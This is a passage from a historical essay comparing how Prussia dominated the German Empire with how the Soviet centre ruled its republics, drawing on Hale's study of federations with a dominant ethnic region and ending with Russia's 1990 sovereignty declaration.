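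The Thuringian states therefore did not always vote with Prussia, but they may not have deliberately chosen to oppose it this time. According to Die Grenzboten, two delegates, reportedly those of Hesse and Brunswick, cast 16 of the 30 votes as proxies for absent colleagues, so some governments may have learned that they had defeated Prussia only from the newspapers.

Bismarck offered his resignation. The official explanation, as reported in *Why Bismark Wanted to Resign* in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, was that states with 7.5 million people had outvoted states with more than 30 million. Bismarck said he could not act on such a decision. He also said that as chancellor he would not use the minority's right to argue its case before the Reichstag, though he had wanted that right in 1866 with such a defeat in mind.

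The emperor refused Bismarck's resignation on 7 April and asked him for proposals for settling such conflicts. The Bundesrat soon accepted the duty it had rejected. The Spectator reported that the states had also agreed to change how they voted on Prussian proposals. It suggested that the crisis most probably arose because delegates, even some Prussian ones, had begun to vote by personal conviction and Bismarck wanted to stop them.

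According to Die Grenzboten, many people at the time looked for a deeper motive behind the chancellor's actions, because a quarrel over postal receipts seemed too small. Whatever his motive, the states' legal victory over Prussia lasted only days, because they could outvote Prussia but had no way to make the chancellor carry out their decision once he refused and the emperor supported him.

Lost votes are a poor guide to the states' influence, however, because most of the bargaining took place before a bill reached the Bundesrat. Höfer quotes the jurist Heinrich Triepel, who wrote in 1907 that every reasonably important law required elaborate negotiation and haggling with the state governments, especially the medium-sized ones. Finance ministers and other leading officials met separately to do this, for example at Heidelberg in 1878, Frankfurt in 1893 and Berlin in 1903. Bills then usually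 passed with a clear majority on Prussia's side, but the final votes don't show any concessions Prussia had made to win that majority.

### What moved to the centre

The Empire took over much of German law. It had a criminal code from 1871. Parliament held its final vote on a law organising the courts in December 1876, according to the register of the Reichstagsprotokolle, and the law entered the statute book on 27 January 1877. A common civil code covering contracts, property and family matters came into force in 1900. The states still appointed most judges and ran most courts, but those courts increasingly applied law made in Berlin. Bavaria kept its own supreme court even after the imperial court in Leipzig opened in 1879.

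The Empire also acquired a government, though nobody officially called it one. In 1871 the chancellor was its only minister. The Empire then added separate offices for railways (1873), justice (1877), the treasury and the interior (both 1879), the navy (1889) and the colonies (1907). A law of March 1878 let the heads of these offices act as the chancellor's deputies. The Bavarian and Württemberg ministers objected to the law, and Bismarck answered them in a long Reichstag speech. The office heads remained the chancellor's subordinates, so the smaller states had at least avoided an imperial cabinet responsible to the Reichstag.

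Finance changed more slowly, and the states still covered the Empire's shortfalls in proportion to their populations. By the 1905 census figures in Höfer, Prussia would have paid 61.5% of any shortfall, Bavaria 10.8%, Saxony 7.4%, Württemberg 3.8% and Baden 3.3%. Because contributions didn't depend on wealth, a poor Thuringian principality owed as much per inhabitant as Hamburg, despite having a much smaller tax base.

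New tariffs in 1879 could have freed the Empire from relying on these payments, but the Reichstag prevented this with the Franckenstein clause. The clause let the Empire keep only the first 130 million marks a year from customs and the tobacco tax. The rest went to the states, again by population, and the Empire then had to ask them for contributions to cover its spending. Huber thought this blatantly contradicted the constitution, but Windell considers the violation only technical, because most of the constitution could be changed by ordinary legislation. The clause kept the Empire dependent on the states even as its customs income rose.

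Article 4 of the constitution gave the Empire very wide powers of taxation, so it could legally have taxed incomes and property too. But the state governments insisted that direct taxes belonged to them, and Windell judges that the Empire found it politically almost impossible to levy any until after 1900. It introduced an inheritance tax in 1906. The most valuable protection of the states' finances was therefore a political custom, which had begun to weaken before the war.

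### Who absorbed whom?

The army, which largely adopted Prussian practice, is the best evidence for the older view that unification made Germany Prussian. That view fits the tax system less well and Bavaria badly. Otto Pflanze expressed it in a 1963 biography that Windell quotes, writing that the victories of 1866 and 1870 extended "the essential features of the Prussian system" to the rest of Germany.

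Haardt's Cambridge thesis, *The Federal Evolution of Imperial Germany (1871-1918)*, gives almost the opposite account. Bismarck designed a weak federal centre that depended on the states, so that the union could become tighter or looser as the Prussian monarchy required. Over the following decades, however, imperial officials gained control of the Prussian administration and used it to take on more and more tasks. By 1914, Haardt argues, Germany was a centralised state. The Reichstag and the chancellor's imperial government now shaped national policy, a role the monarchs' governments had once filled together.

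Both accounts can explain why the same men held Prussian and imperial posts. On the older view, this put Prussians in charge of the Empire, while on Haardt's it let imperial officials direct Prussia. The best way to choose between them would be to find cases in which the imperial offices and the Prussian ministries disagreed, and see which side gave way. In one such case, Prussia's interests as a railway operator helped to defeat an imperial plan, but that was in the 1870s, before most of the change Haardt describes. The central government's seizure of Prussia's government in 1932 would fit his account, though it happened under a different constitution.

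Windell calls the period up to 1880 *A Chronicle of Failure* in his subtitle. He documents problems including the Empire's narrow income, the Franckenstein clause and the states' resistance over railways. He rejects the idea that Bismarck wanted to dissolve Prussia into the Empire, and argues that Bismarck differed from the king and the Prussian conservatives in believing that Prussia's true interests and the Empire's were identical. Windell and Haardt disagree less than they seem to, since a centre that was weak in 1880 could have become strong by 1914.

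Höfer's work is harder to reconcile with Haardt's. Höfer complains that historians have concentrated on Prussia and the Reichstag and neglected the other state governments, which went on bargaining over imperial laws. He studies finance, where a change in imperial taxes immediately affected every state's budget and the states had the most reason to fight. They may well have had less influence over naval or colonial policy. Haardt seems right that the central government grew stronger, but it does not seem to have been able to ignore Bavaria, Saxony or Württemberg when it needed money.

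### How the Prussian franchise held back reform

Until the revolution of November 1918, Prussia elected the lower house of its own parliament, the Landtag, by a three-class system. Officials in each district ranked the voters by the direct tax they paid, then divided the list into three classes that each paid a third of the total. Each class chose the same number of electors, who then elected the deputies.

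Suppose 1,000 voters pay 30,000 marks in tax between them. If the 40 richest pay the first 10,000, the next 160 pay the second 10,000, and the other 800 pay the rest, each of the 40 has twenty times as much influence as each of the 800. The same men had equal votes in Reichstag elections.

This affected the whole Empire because the chancellor, as Prussian prime minister, usually needed the Landtag to pass Prussia's budget and laws as well as the Reichstag to pass the Empire's. If he made concessions to a democratic majority in the Reichstag, he risked losing the support of the conservatives who dominated the Landtag. The Landtag couldn't instruct Prussia's delegates in the Bundesrat, but it could cause serious trouble for the minister who did.

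Voters elsewhere in Germany couldn't change the Prussian franchise either, so state autonomy protected the Prussian aristocracy from the German electorate, as well as protecting Bavaria's beer tax. Höfer lists the right to decide on their own constitutions first among the rights the states had in their own name. The Empire could have taken over that power only by amending the imperial constitution, and Prussia could block any amendment by itself, including one to make the chancellor responsible to the Reichstag.

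An equal franchise in Prussia would have removed a major reason for chancellors to resist reform, but it would not have guaranteed a democratic Empire. The king would still have appointed the ministers, and the other princes did not want to become subjects of an all-German parliament.

### The four tests in 1914

The larger states still ran many of their own affairs. They had every power the constitution didn't give to the Empire, including control over schools and most of the police, and they administered many imperial laws. Bavaria also had its own army, postal service and railways. At the other extreme, Prussia administered Waldeck.

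The other states' ability to refuse common decisions was much weaker, and it depended on the subject. A single state could block changes to its own reserved rights, and Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg could together block any constitutional amendment, which took 14 votes. Every formal extension of imperial power therefore passed with fewer than 14 votes against it, which suggests the three kingdoms accepted a good deal of centralisation or traded their consent for something else. They had no veto over ordinary laws or new imperial offices, and much of the central government's growth came through these.

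The states had more autonomy over money and staff than their weakness in the Bundesrat would suggest. The Empire had no general tax service of its own, so state officials collected its customs and taxes. For several of those taxes, the state governments kept 15% of the receipts to cover the cost. Höfer counts only 15 financial administrations for the 25 states, because some of the smaller states had handed the work to others, mainly to Prussia.

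None of the smaller states could credibly threaten to leave. The constitution called the union eternal, and Ludwig had thought independence impossible in 1870, even before forty years of shared laws, tariffs and railways. Prussia, however, did consider leaving. In March 1890, after his allies had lost their Reichstag majority, Bismarck told the Prussian cabinet that the princes had made the treaties and could therefore cancel them. As Haardt describes the plan, the king of Prussia would give up the imperial crown, and all the princes would withdraw together and found a new union with a much weaker parliament, or none. The other princes would have left only because Prussia had decided to. The scheme and Bismarck's career both ended because of his growing breach with the young emperor, William II.

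## Did Russia rule the other Soviet republics, or did the Soviet centre rule them all?

In the summer of 1922 the Bolsheviks controlled most of the former Russian Empire, but legally it was still several states. The Russian republic (RSFSR) was by far the largest. Ukraine, Belorussia, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan had their own soviet governments, tied to Moscow by treaties and the Communist Party. Joseph Stalin, the party's general secretary, wanted to bring these republics into the RSFSR as autonomous units, a plan known as "autonomisation". The Russian government would then have governed the whole country, and the other republics would have stopped being separate states, much as Hanover did when Prussia annexed it in 1866.

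### The quarrel of 1922

Vladimir Lenin, the head of the Soviet government, objected even though he was seriously ill. He wanted a new union above the Russian republic (RSFSR), which would be one member among several. The Militant, an American socialist newspaper, reprints a note in which he insisted that a Russian, a Ukrainian, a Georgian and others take turns presiding over the union's executive committee.

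Lenin won the argument about the union's form. On 30 December 1922 the RSFSR, Ukraine, Belorussia and a Transcaucasian federation of Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan founded the Soviet Union. The founding declaration called it a free federation of peoples "equal in rights" (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Declaration of the First Constitution*). The Union's Central Executive Committee, which acted as the legislature between congresses, had one chairman for each of the four republics.

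That same day Lenin began dictating the notes translated in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Question of Nationalities or "Autonomisation"*, which show how little he trusted the new union. Felix Dzerzhinsky had just told him about a dispute in Georgia, where local communists had resisted Moscow's terms for joining and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, Moscow's most powerful official in the Caucasus, had used violence. Lenin concluded that the freedom to leave the union would be "a mere scrap of paper". The Bolsheviks had kept the tsarist administration almost unchanged, and he expected its officials to bully non-Russians whatever the treaty promised.

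None of the three men Lenin criticised was Russian. Stalin and Ordzhonikidze were Georgians, and Dzerzhinsky was a Pole. Lenin said that Russified members of other nations tend to overdo the Russian frame of mind, and he called Stalin a "Great-Russian bully". In his view, Russian domination did not need Russians at the top. We therefore can't settle who ruled the Soviet Union from its leaders' nationalities alone.

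Lenin thought formal equality was not enough, and that the larger nation should accept unequal treatment to make up for past wrongs. He wanted strict rules protecting local languages, drafted by people who lived in the republics. He suggested that the next congress might limit the union to military and diplomatic affairs and return full control of everything else to the republics.

That sounds like a confederation, but Lenin added that "Party authority" could make up for any lack of co-ordination between Moscow and the republics' ministries. He could let the republics have their own ministries because he assumed that the people running them would obey one party. Stalin assumed this too, so the two men were arguing about the state, not the party that controlled it.

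Lenin was too ill to attend the party congress of April 1923. In his speech there, *Discours au XIIe Congrès du P. C. U. S (extraits)* (1923), Christian Rakovsky, who headed Ukraine's government, told the delegates that they needed Lenin's authority. He said that the party was making fatal errors on the national question and that he was struck by how calmly its members were taking them.

### Three constitutions

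The 1924 constitution gave the republics several formal checks (translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *First Union Constitution*, 1924). Later constitutions, including the second in 1936, kept the main ones (Stalin, *Constitution of the U.S.S.R.*, 1936; Bucknell University, *1936 Constitution of the USSR*).

| Formal check | 1924 | 1936 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to leave | Article 4 | Article 17 | Article 72 |
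| No change of territory without the republic's consent | Article 6 | Article 18 | Article 78 |
| Seats for each union republic in the Soviet of Nationalities | 5 | 25 | 32 |
| Seats for each autonomous republic | 1 or 5 (translations differ) | 11 | 11 |

The Soviet of Nationalities was one of two legislative chambers. Seats in the other were allotted by population, and a law needed the approval of both. This resembles the American arrangement that Mill admired, but the republics' representation was less equal than it looks, because smaller ethnic units inside the republics also had seats and most of those units were in Russia.

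Translations of the 1924 constitution differ on how many seats each autonomous republic had. Seventeen Moments gives one, but rrc.ge's *Basic Law (The Constitution) of the Union of the Soviet Socialist Republics* gives five, as does Bibliotekar.ru's *Soviet Russia. Brief history of the USSR*, so five is probably right. The Militant counts 21 autonomous republics and regions within the RSFSR by late 1922. Even at one seat each, these would have raised the RSFSR's total from five seats to 26, against Ukraine's five.

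The imbalance shrank as the number of union republics grew. *Federalism in Eastern Europe during and after Communism* (Hughes, 2017) counts 15 union republics, 20 autonomous republics, eight autonomous regions and ten autonomous areas in the late 1970s. Each union republic had 32 seats, each autonomous republic 11, each autonomous region five and each autonomous area one, for a total of 750. The RSFSR contained 16 of the autonomous republics, five of the regions and all ten areas. Including the RSFSR's own 32 seats, its territory had 243, or 32.4% of the total.

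Russia's share of the seats, about a third, was close to Prussia's 29.3% in the Bundesrat, but the Soviet rules on paper gave the smaller members more protection. Prussia had to cast its votes as a bloc, while the Soviet seat rules did not require deputies from Tatarstan or Dagestan, which were part of Russia, to vote with deputies from Moscow. The other 14 republics had two-thirds of the seats, enough to stop any law.

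Other parts of the 1924 constitution were much less favourable to the republics, even read literally. If the two chambers couldn't agree, the question could go to the Congress of Soviets, a larger assembly with one deputy for every 25,000 urban electors or 125,000 rural inhabitants, so Russia's larger population gave it more weight at the last stage. The Congress also approved the membership of the Soviet of Nationalities and could amend the constitution. It needed every republic's approval only to limit or abolish the right to leave, which was the right republics were least able to use.

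The republics could object to decrees of the Union government, but an objection didn't suspend the decree. Article 59 did let a republic suspend an order from an individual Union commissar (minister) if the order plainly conflicted with the constitution or with Union or republican law. But the republic had to notify Moscow at once, and the Union's executive could annul the republic's own acts.

The Supreme Court gave the republics little help against the Union government. It could rule on whether a republic's laws were constitutional when the Union executive asked it to, but it could not do the same for Union laws. The Presidium, the Union's standing committee, named seven of the court's eleven members, and one of the eleven represented the security police. A republic's government had no right to bring a case.

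In *В чем суть советского федерализма?* (*What Is the Essence of Soviet Federalism?*, 1924), the Soviet jurist Georgy Gurvich openly describes a tightly knit, centralised state that admits federal principles only because the national question is still unsettled.

### One party and one list of appointments

The republics' votes mattered less because the republics did not choose how to cast them. Bavaria's delegates in the Bundesrat took instructions from ministers appointed by the king of Bavaria, whereas a Ukrainian deputy in the Soviet of Nationalities belonged to a Ukrainian Communist Party that was a branch of the party in Moscow. In 1919, before the Union existed, the party's congress had given the central committees of Ukraine and other soviet republics the rank of regional committees, wholly subordinate to the party's own Central Committee.

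The party required lower bodies to carry out the decisions of higher ones, and its rules applied to members wherever they worked. It also chose the candidates for the soviets, usually one for each seat. A deputy who opposed a Union law would therefore have been disobeying the organisation that had given him his seat, his job and probably his flat. Hughes writes that communist federations had an intricate structure of mutual vetoes, while "real decisional power lay in party bodies".

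Moscow also controlled careers. Party committees had to approve appointments to important posts, which they kept on lists known together as the *nomenklatura*. The central leadership's list included the heads of the republics' parties and governments. After Stalin's death, the first secretary of a republic's party usually belonged to the local nationality, but the second secretary, who oversaw appointments, was often a Russian or another Slav sent from outside.

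The New York Review of Books recounts that Stalin sent Lazar Kaganovich, a personal favourite, to run Ukraine's party in the 1920s. Sixty years later Mikhail Gorbachev replaced the Kazakh who had led Kazakhstan's party for more than two decades with a Russian from outside the republic. Riots followed in December 1986. Hughes links them to Moscow's attempt to fight corruption by changing the ethnic balance of the republic's leadership. Moscow could still make the appointment, but Kazakhs had come to regard the post as theirs.

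This explains why the republics did not use their right to leave. The constitutions of 1924, 1936 and 1977 set out no procedure for leaving, and a republic's leaders would have had to start the process themselves. Moscow could remove those leaders before they acted, and under Stalin it could also have them shot.

### Ministries, the plan and the police

The 1924 constitution divided the work of government as follows.

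| Field | Who ran it in the republics |
|---|---|
| Foreign affairs, army and navy, foreign trade, transport, post and telegraph | Union commissariats, through delegates who answered directly to Moscow |
| Industry, food supply, labour, finance, inspection | The republics' commissariats, carrying out Union orders |
| Agriculture, interior, justice, education, health, social welfare | The republics' commissariats |

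The Union also had some power over the fields in the last row. It could set general principles for education, public health, land use and criminal law. Agriculture was on the republics' list, but that gave them little protection. From 1929 Moscow forced peasants across the country into collective farms, and late that year it created a Union commissariat for agriculture.

The Soviet centre also controlled the republics' finances. The Union approved a single budget that included those of the republics, and it could increase or reduce their revenue. The republics needed its permission for loans and extra taxes. In the German Empire, by contrast, the centre had to ask the states for contributions, and state officials collected most of the taxes.

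The five-year plans, which began in 1928, tightened this control. A steelworks in Ukraine received its production targets, investment and much of its supplies through a ministry in Moscow. The Ukrainian government couldn't close it, move it to other work or keep its profits. The share of industry that each level controlled varied, because Moscow kept moving enterprises between levels. Nikita Khrushchev transferred most of them to regional economic councils in 1957, which gave local officials real influence over investment, but his successors restored the central ministries in 1965. Moscow kept control of the economy throughout, since it could hand over thousands of factories and later take them back. In general, it kept the arms industry and most heavy industry, and the republics had more say over consumer goods, food processing and local services.

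The Union commanded the army, and the 1924 constitution put the Union's police administration in charge of the security police branches in every republic. Hughes describes the armed forces, the police and the later security agency, the KGB, as Russian-dominated. Russians were overrepresented in the upper ranks.

The famine of 1932–33 is the worst example of what these powers could do. Ukraine's leaders told Moscow that its grain quota was too high. Moscow reduced it, but not by enough, and collectors went on taking grain while millions starved. In *The Soviet Nationalities Policy in the 1930s*, a 2002 conference paper, the historian Terry Martin argues that the campaign was aimed mainly at peasants, with some role for hostility to Ukrainian nationalism. Others give the national motive much more weight, and Ukraine officially regards the famine as genocide. On either view, the republic's government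 could not protect its population from an order that was killing them.

### Language, culture and jobs

Yet the same party worked hard to build up non-Russian nations. Martin explains this as a way to prevent separatism. Lenin and Stalin had seen nationalism spread during the civil war and feared that non-Russians would regard any central government as a Russian empire. They therefore supported what Martin calls four "forms" of nationhood.

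- **Territory.** Besides the republics, there were thousands of national districts and village soviets in the 1920s.
- **Elites.** Members of the local nationality were supposed to fill most posts in government, industry and education.
- **Language.** Officials were supposed to work in the local language. This was the hardest part, and Martin finds that it rarely went beyond the superficial.
- **Culture.** The state paid for national museums, operas, costumes, poets and folklore, as long as none of them conflicted with socialism.

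In *Practical Resolution of the National Question*, from June 1923, Stalin opened the Politburo's draft programme with proposals to strengthen communist cadres recruited from local people. The Reviews in History review of Martin's *The Affirmative Action Empire* describes the resulting policy, *korenizatsiia* (indigenisation), as mass recruitment of non-Russians into the party. The policy was meant to make Soviet power feel local and so extend its reach.

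Kaganovich pursued this policy energetically in Ukraine. According to The New York Review of Books, he threatened to dismiss headmasters who didn't teach in Ukrainian, and studied the language himself. The party, trade unions and universities there promoted Ukrainians over Russians. Uzbeks, Tajiks, Kazakhs and Kyrgyz rose quickly in the parties of their own republics.

Ukrainians gained schools and careers from this but were not free to reject it. The same official who defended the Ukrainian language had been sent from Moscow to enforce the party line. Martin's *Interpreting the new archival signals* (1999) argues that the leadership deliberately divided the bureaucracy into soft-line and hard-line institutions. On this account, a commissar of education could sincerely promote a national culture while the police pursued people who took it too far.

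Martin argues that by the end of 1932 Stalin had concluded that the policy was failing. It had encouraged some republican leaders to set local interests against Moscow's, and resistance to collectivisation was stronger in non-Russian regions. Stalin also feared that foreign governments might influence minorities near the borders, and Russian party members resented their own treatment. Between 1933 and 1938 he changed course. The state closed most of the small national territories, leaving 51 by 1939. It began to celebrate Russians as "first among equals", and it deported or otherwise ethnically cleansed at least nine nationalities by 1938.

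The larger republics kept their institutions, however. The state cut back indigenisation and stopped advertising it, but went on training non-Russian elites and promoting national identities, so Martin rejects the common claim that Stalin abolished the policy. From 1938 people also had to take their parents' nationality in their passports and could not change it later. Until then they could choose, and in the 1920s the party had celebrated when Grigory Petrovsky, a Russified Bolshevik who represented Ukraine as a chairman of the Union's executive committee, declared himself Ukrainian again.

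After Stalin, and especially under Leonid Brezhnev (1964–82), leaders of the republics stayed in office much longer and gained more control over local jobs. Sharaf Rashidov led Uzbekistan's party from 1959 until he died in 1983. For years, officials there reported far more cotton than farmers had grown, and the central government paid for the missing cotton. Uzbekistan's leaders had a kind of autonomy, but it depended on hiding such practices and on the central government not looking closely.

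According to surveys Martin cites, by the 1980s both Russians and members of the local nationality believed that the local nationality had an advantage in jobs and education in most republics, the exceptions being Ukraine, Belorussia and Moldavia. Children with one Russian parent and one local parent most often registered as the local nationality. By the 1970s, more Russians were leaving the Caucasian republics than arriving, and the same became true of four Central Asian republics in the 1980s. This evidence doesn't directly measure who was hired, but it fits poorly with the view that Russian settlers were privileged everywhere.

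Language, however, favoured Russians. Weeks (2010) notes in *Russification / Sovietization* that the state never openly advocated cultural assimilation but presumed that citizens would use Russian as the "all-union" language. An Uzbek could go to school and work in Uzbek but would need Russian for a career in the army, in a Moscow ministry or in most advanced science, while a Russian could usually manage anywhere without learning Uzbek.

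Republics could occasionally resist on such questions. In 1978 a draft constitution for Georgia dropped Georgian as the republic's state language. Thousands demonstrated in Tbilisi, and the authorities restored the clause within hours. This is one of the few clear cases after Stalin in which people in a smaller republic openly opposed a change that Moscow favoured and won, and they did so without using any of the formal checks in the Union constitution.

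### The largest republic had the fewest institutions

The Russian republic (RSFSR) had fewer institutions of its own than the other republics did, which one would not expect if it ruled them. It had a government and a legislature, but for most of the Soviet period it lacked the separate Communist Party, academy of sciences and security service that the other republics had. *The Makeup and Breakup of Ethnofederal States* (Hale 2005) describes this as a deliberate disadvantage, meant to avoid frightening the other nationalities.

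Russia's lack of its own Communist Party organisation mattered most. A party secretary in Kyiv could at least speak for Ukraine inside the Soviet Communist Party, which made the decisions, but nobody held the same position for Russia. Its provincial party secretaries dealt directly with the Central Committee in Moscow, each on behalf of one province.

Russians didn't need separate institutions to have influence, because the all-Union ones were in Moscow and employed many Russians. An ambitious Russian scientist could join the Soviet Academy and lose little. Russia's lack of its own institutions might therefore show only that Russia already controlled the centre, which would make its position similar to Prussia's.

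Martin's *The russification of the RSFSR* (1998) gives a reason to doubt that the Soviet centre was simply Russia's government under another name. Such a government would have had no reason to fear a strong Russian republic, but the Soviet leadership feared that one would provoke nationalism elsewhere and threaten the centre, a danger Stalin had foreseen in 1922. The paper describes the RSFSR as a compromise, half Russian and half central, that did not defend Russian national interests. In the 1930s the party gave Russians more recognition by closing minority institutions in the Russian provinces of the RSFSR, but it still refused them a full national republic.

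In the quarrel of 1922, Stalin's plan would have made the government of the RSFSR the government of the whole state. Lenin's plan made the other republics formally equal to Russia, but left Russia with a government separate from the Union's. That government was no threat to the centre as long as the party controlled it, and became a rival only in 1990.

### Who paid?

The best evidence Hale cites supports Yeltsin's complaint that Russia was subsidising the other republics. Analyses that value trade between republics at market prices show that Russia was a net donor, mainly because it sold them oil and gas far below world prices.

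Ordinary accounts could hide such a transfer. Suppose Russia delivers oil that would sell for 100 million roubles at world prices, and another republic pays the official price of 40 million. The planners' books record a sale of 40 million, fully paid. At world prices, Russia has given away 60 million. The estimated transfer therefore depends on which prices the analyst uses, and it would have grown when world oil prices jumped in the 1970s. This helps explain how several republics could sincerely believe that Moscow was exploiting them while Russians believed the opposite.

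Central Asia probably benefited most from the transfers. Hale connects them to the region's rapid development compared with neighbouring areas across the Soviet border, and Martin cites the economists Alec Nove and J. A. Newth, who found that the Central Asian republics received a disproportionate share of central spending.

Russia could have subsidised the other republics and still been an imperial power, since empires often spend more on their outer territories than they collect there. Who chose to pay the subsidies matters more. Prussia's ministers could influence imperial spending and use it for Prussian purposes. In the Soviet Union, the Union government rather than the RSFSR's set the price of Russian oil, and until 1990 no elected Russian parliament could object.

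### An empire or a builder of nations?

Smith's *Hegemony of Content* reports a consensus among scholars that the Soviet Union was an empire, "if a strange and contradictory one". The case for calling it an empire is strong. The Bolsheviks reconquered much of the tsars' territory by force, and in 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Moscow appointed the republics' leaders, people generally needed Russian to advance, and from the 1930s official history presented Russians as the elder brother of the other peoples. The RSFSR did lack its own academy of sciences, but that disadvantage was minor compared with what Estonians deported to Siberia in 1949 suffered.

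In *The USSR as a Communal Apartment* (1994), the historian Yuri Slezkine argued, as The Nation summarises it, that the Soviet state was built by encouraging many ethnic groups to claim rights and territories. This challenged the older description of the country as a "prison of nations". The title compares the republics to families with separate rooms in a shared flat. The comparison captures how seriously the state took national differences, but it can make the arrangement sound more voluntary than it was, because the Soviet centre chose the republics' leaders.

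Martin's account fits the evidence better than either picture alone, because it explains why the same state did both things. He follows the political scientist Mark Beissinger in treating "empire" mainly as a matter of perception. Early Soviet policy tried to keep non-Russians from seeing the state as Russian. From 1933 Stalin kept much of the nation-building but openly ranked Russians first. The state used schools and passports to teach Ukrainians and Georgians that they belonged to ancient nations with a right to self-determination, while official propaganda told them to be grateful to a superior nation. Martin calls this a recipe for making people feel that they lived in an empire.

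The two readings mostly concern different questions: who took the decisions, and whose language and culture the centre favoured. The party centre took the decisions, and it overrode Russian interests when it wanted to. In the 1920s it asked Russians in the republics to learn local languages and excluded them from preferential hiring. It also gave away Russian oil for decades. But from the 1930s onwards it favoured Russian language and culture.

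### The republics' real autonomy

The four tests give different answers at different times.

| Test | Late 1920s | Late 1930s | About 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own affairs | Schools, culture, health and some local administration | Institutions survive, but the purges destroy much of their leadership | Schools, culture and much local administration |
| Can refuse a common decision | Can object and bargain within the party | Almost never | Occasionally, as in Georgia in 1978 |
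| Controls money and staff | Local people promoted, budget set by the Union | Moscow controls both | Wide control of local jobs, little of the budget |
| Can leave | No | No | No |

The republics' position improved after Stalin, but the improvement depended on Moscow's willingness to leave local leaders alone. Gorbachev showed how quickly the centre could change course when he replaced Kazakhstan's leader in 1986. The Baltic republics had been independent between the wars, so they could imagine surviving outside the union, but their leaders could not leave while the party and the police obeyed Moscow.

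Prussia dominated Germany through its own government, but it still had to bargain with the other states because it could not dismiss their princes and ministers. The RSFSR's government had no comparable control over the Soviet centre. Yet the smaller Soviet republics had far less power to refuse the centre's demands than Bavaria or Saxony had to refuse Prussia's, because the centre chose the republics' leaders. Whoever ran Prussia's government also had a large share in running Germany, whereas before 1990 a prime minister of the RSFSR could not even set the price of Russian oil in Ukraine.

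## How often do lopsided federations break up, and why did the Soviet Union?

Hale tried to list every federation since the Second World War that had set aside at least one unit for a particular ethnic group and held meaningful regional elections. He found 27, leaving out some island microstates for which he lacked reliable data. Fourteen had a core ethnic region (a unit with a majority of the population or a 20-point lead over the next largest). Seven of the fourteen collapsed, while none of the other thirteen did.

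### What Hale counted

Hale counts a federation as collapsed if the central government loses control of more than half of the ethnic minority units for at least a year, or if a civil war suspends normal government across the whole country for at least a year. One secession isn't enough, unless the unit that leaves was the only minority unit. By this definition, Malaysia survived Singapore's departure in 1965, and Russia survived the 1994–96 war in which Chechnya won de facto independence.

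| Outcome by 2004 | With a core ethnic region | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Survived as a peaceful federation | Belgium, Bosnia, Tanzania | Canada, Ghana, South Africa, Switzerland |
| State survived, ethnic federalism ended | Indonesia (1949–50), Cameroon (1961–72), Pakistan (1985–99) | Nigeria's second and third republics (one case), Papua New Guinea (1977–90) |
| Survived with limited violence or one secession | Serbia and Montenegro | Ethiopia, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria (from 1999), Russia, Spain |
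| Broke up | Mali Federation (1960), Senegambia (1982–89), Soviet Union (1990–91), Czechoslovakia (1990–92) | None |
| Large-scale civil war | Nigeria (1960–66), Pakistan (1970–71), Yugoslavia (1990–91) | None |

Pakistan collapsed because its western half kept the largest unit out of power, not because that unit dominated the federation. The Bengali-speaking East had most of the people, but the army and the government were based in the West. When an eastern party won an outright majority in the election of December 1970, the president refused to let it form a government. Civil war followed, India intervened, and the East became Bangladesh.

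Gambia, the smaller partner in Senegambia, feared that Senegal would absorb it. Gambia put off integration for years and demanded a rotating presidency, which Senegal refused. The Mali Federation, a union of Senegal and what is now Mali, lasted two months. Its leaders couldn't agree on how to share power, and Senegal, the larger member, suspected that it was getting a bad economic deal.

### Three ways a dominant unit endangers a union

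Hale's first mechanism is dual power, in which two governments claim authority over the same territory and people. He starts from the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, who found that revolutions tend to occur when a rival claims the right to govern, many people support the claim, some members of the existing government join the rival, and the government can't or won't suppress the rival.

A core region makes all of this easier. It already has a parliament, officials and a budget, and its leader may represent half the country's voters. It can offer posts to central officials who change sides. A central government can send police into a small province, but doing the same to half the country is much harder and less likely to work. Even if the core's leaders only want better terms within the union, they may leave the country with two governments giving conflicting orders.

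The second mechanism is fear among the smaller units. Suppose the centre promises a small republic a subsidy for ten years. Much of the money would have to come from the core region, which could refuse to pay or press the centre to break its promise. Even if the centre is sincere, the small republic can't be sure the core will let it keep its word. If the core were divided into ten provinces, no single one could block the subsidy, and the centre could play them off against each other.

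The third is what Hale calls community imagining. A core region has its own borders and institutions, so its people can easily picture it as a separate country and wonder whether they would be better off without the rest. If the same people were divided among dozens of provinces, a politician who wanted a separate country for them would first have to define its borders and create its institutions.

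All three depend on the core having institutions that its leaders can turn against the centre, which the Russian republic (RSFSR) lacked until 1990.

### From sovereignty to rival government

The smaller republics challenged Moscow first. Estonia declared its laws supreme over Soviet ones in November 1988, and Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded to Lithuania with an economic blockade, which a large state can impose on a small one.

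That same month, Russia elected a new republican parliament. As Hale explains, its deputies now depended on Russian voters rather than on the party leadership. In May they narrowly chose Boris Yeltsin to lead them, on the third ballot. On 12 June 1990, they voted 907 to 13 to declare Russia sovereign. Russian law would override Soviet law on Russian territory, and the republic claimed the resources there.

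The size of that majority shows that the declaration was more than Yeltsin's personal project. His conservative communist predecessor, Vitaly Vorotnikov, had proposed the first draft and argued that Russia could thrive only with the real attributes of independence, though still inside the Soviet Union. In 1989 the nationalist writer Valentin Rasputin had told the Soviet parliament that "perhaps it is Russia which should leave the Union". He meant to show how absurd the idea was, but it had become much less absurd a year later.

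Other republics followed Russia in what became known as the parade of sovereignties. Ukraine, which most experts had considered fairly loyal to the union, declared sovereignty in July. Russia's example had made this safer, since Gorbachev could hardly blockade Ukraine for doing what the largest republic had already done. A "war of laws" began, in which a factory director in the Urals could receive a Soviet decree and a Russian law on the same subject, with each government claiming that its own took precedence.

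Russian leaders soon extended the struggle to the banks, telling local managers of the Soviet state banks that they could become the owners of their branches if they registered with a new Russian central bank. According to Hale, this effectively liquidated the Soviet state banking system. It was a clear example of Tilly's third condition, because it gave the centre's own employees a reason to change sides. Russia's parliament also decided to hand over much less tax revenue than the Union wanted, and Russia offered lower taxes to enterprises that moved from Soviet to Russian jurisdiction.

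Losing control of this money made it harder for Gorbachev to keep the other republics in the union. He could offer them subsidies, but they had less reason to believe he could pay.

Gorbachev tried to weaken Russia, the core republic. In April 1990 a Soviet law raised the status of the autonomous republics, most of which lay inside Russia, to nearly that of the union republics. Yeltsin offered them more that August, telling them to take as much sovereignty as they could swallow.

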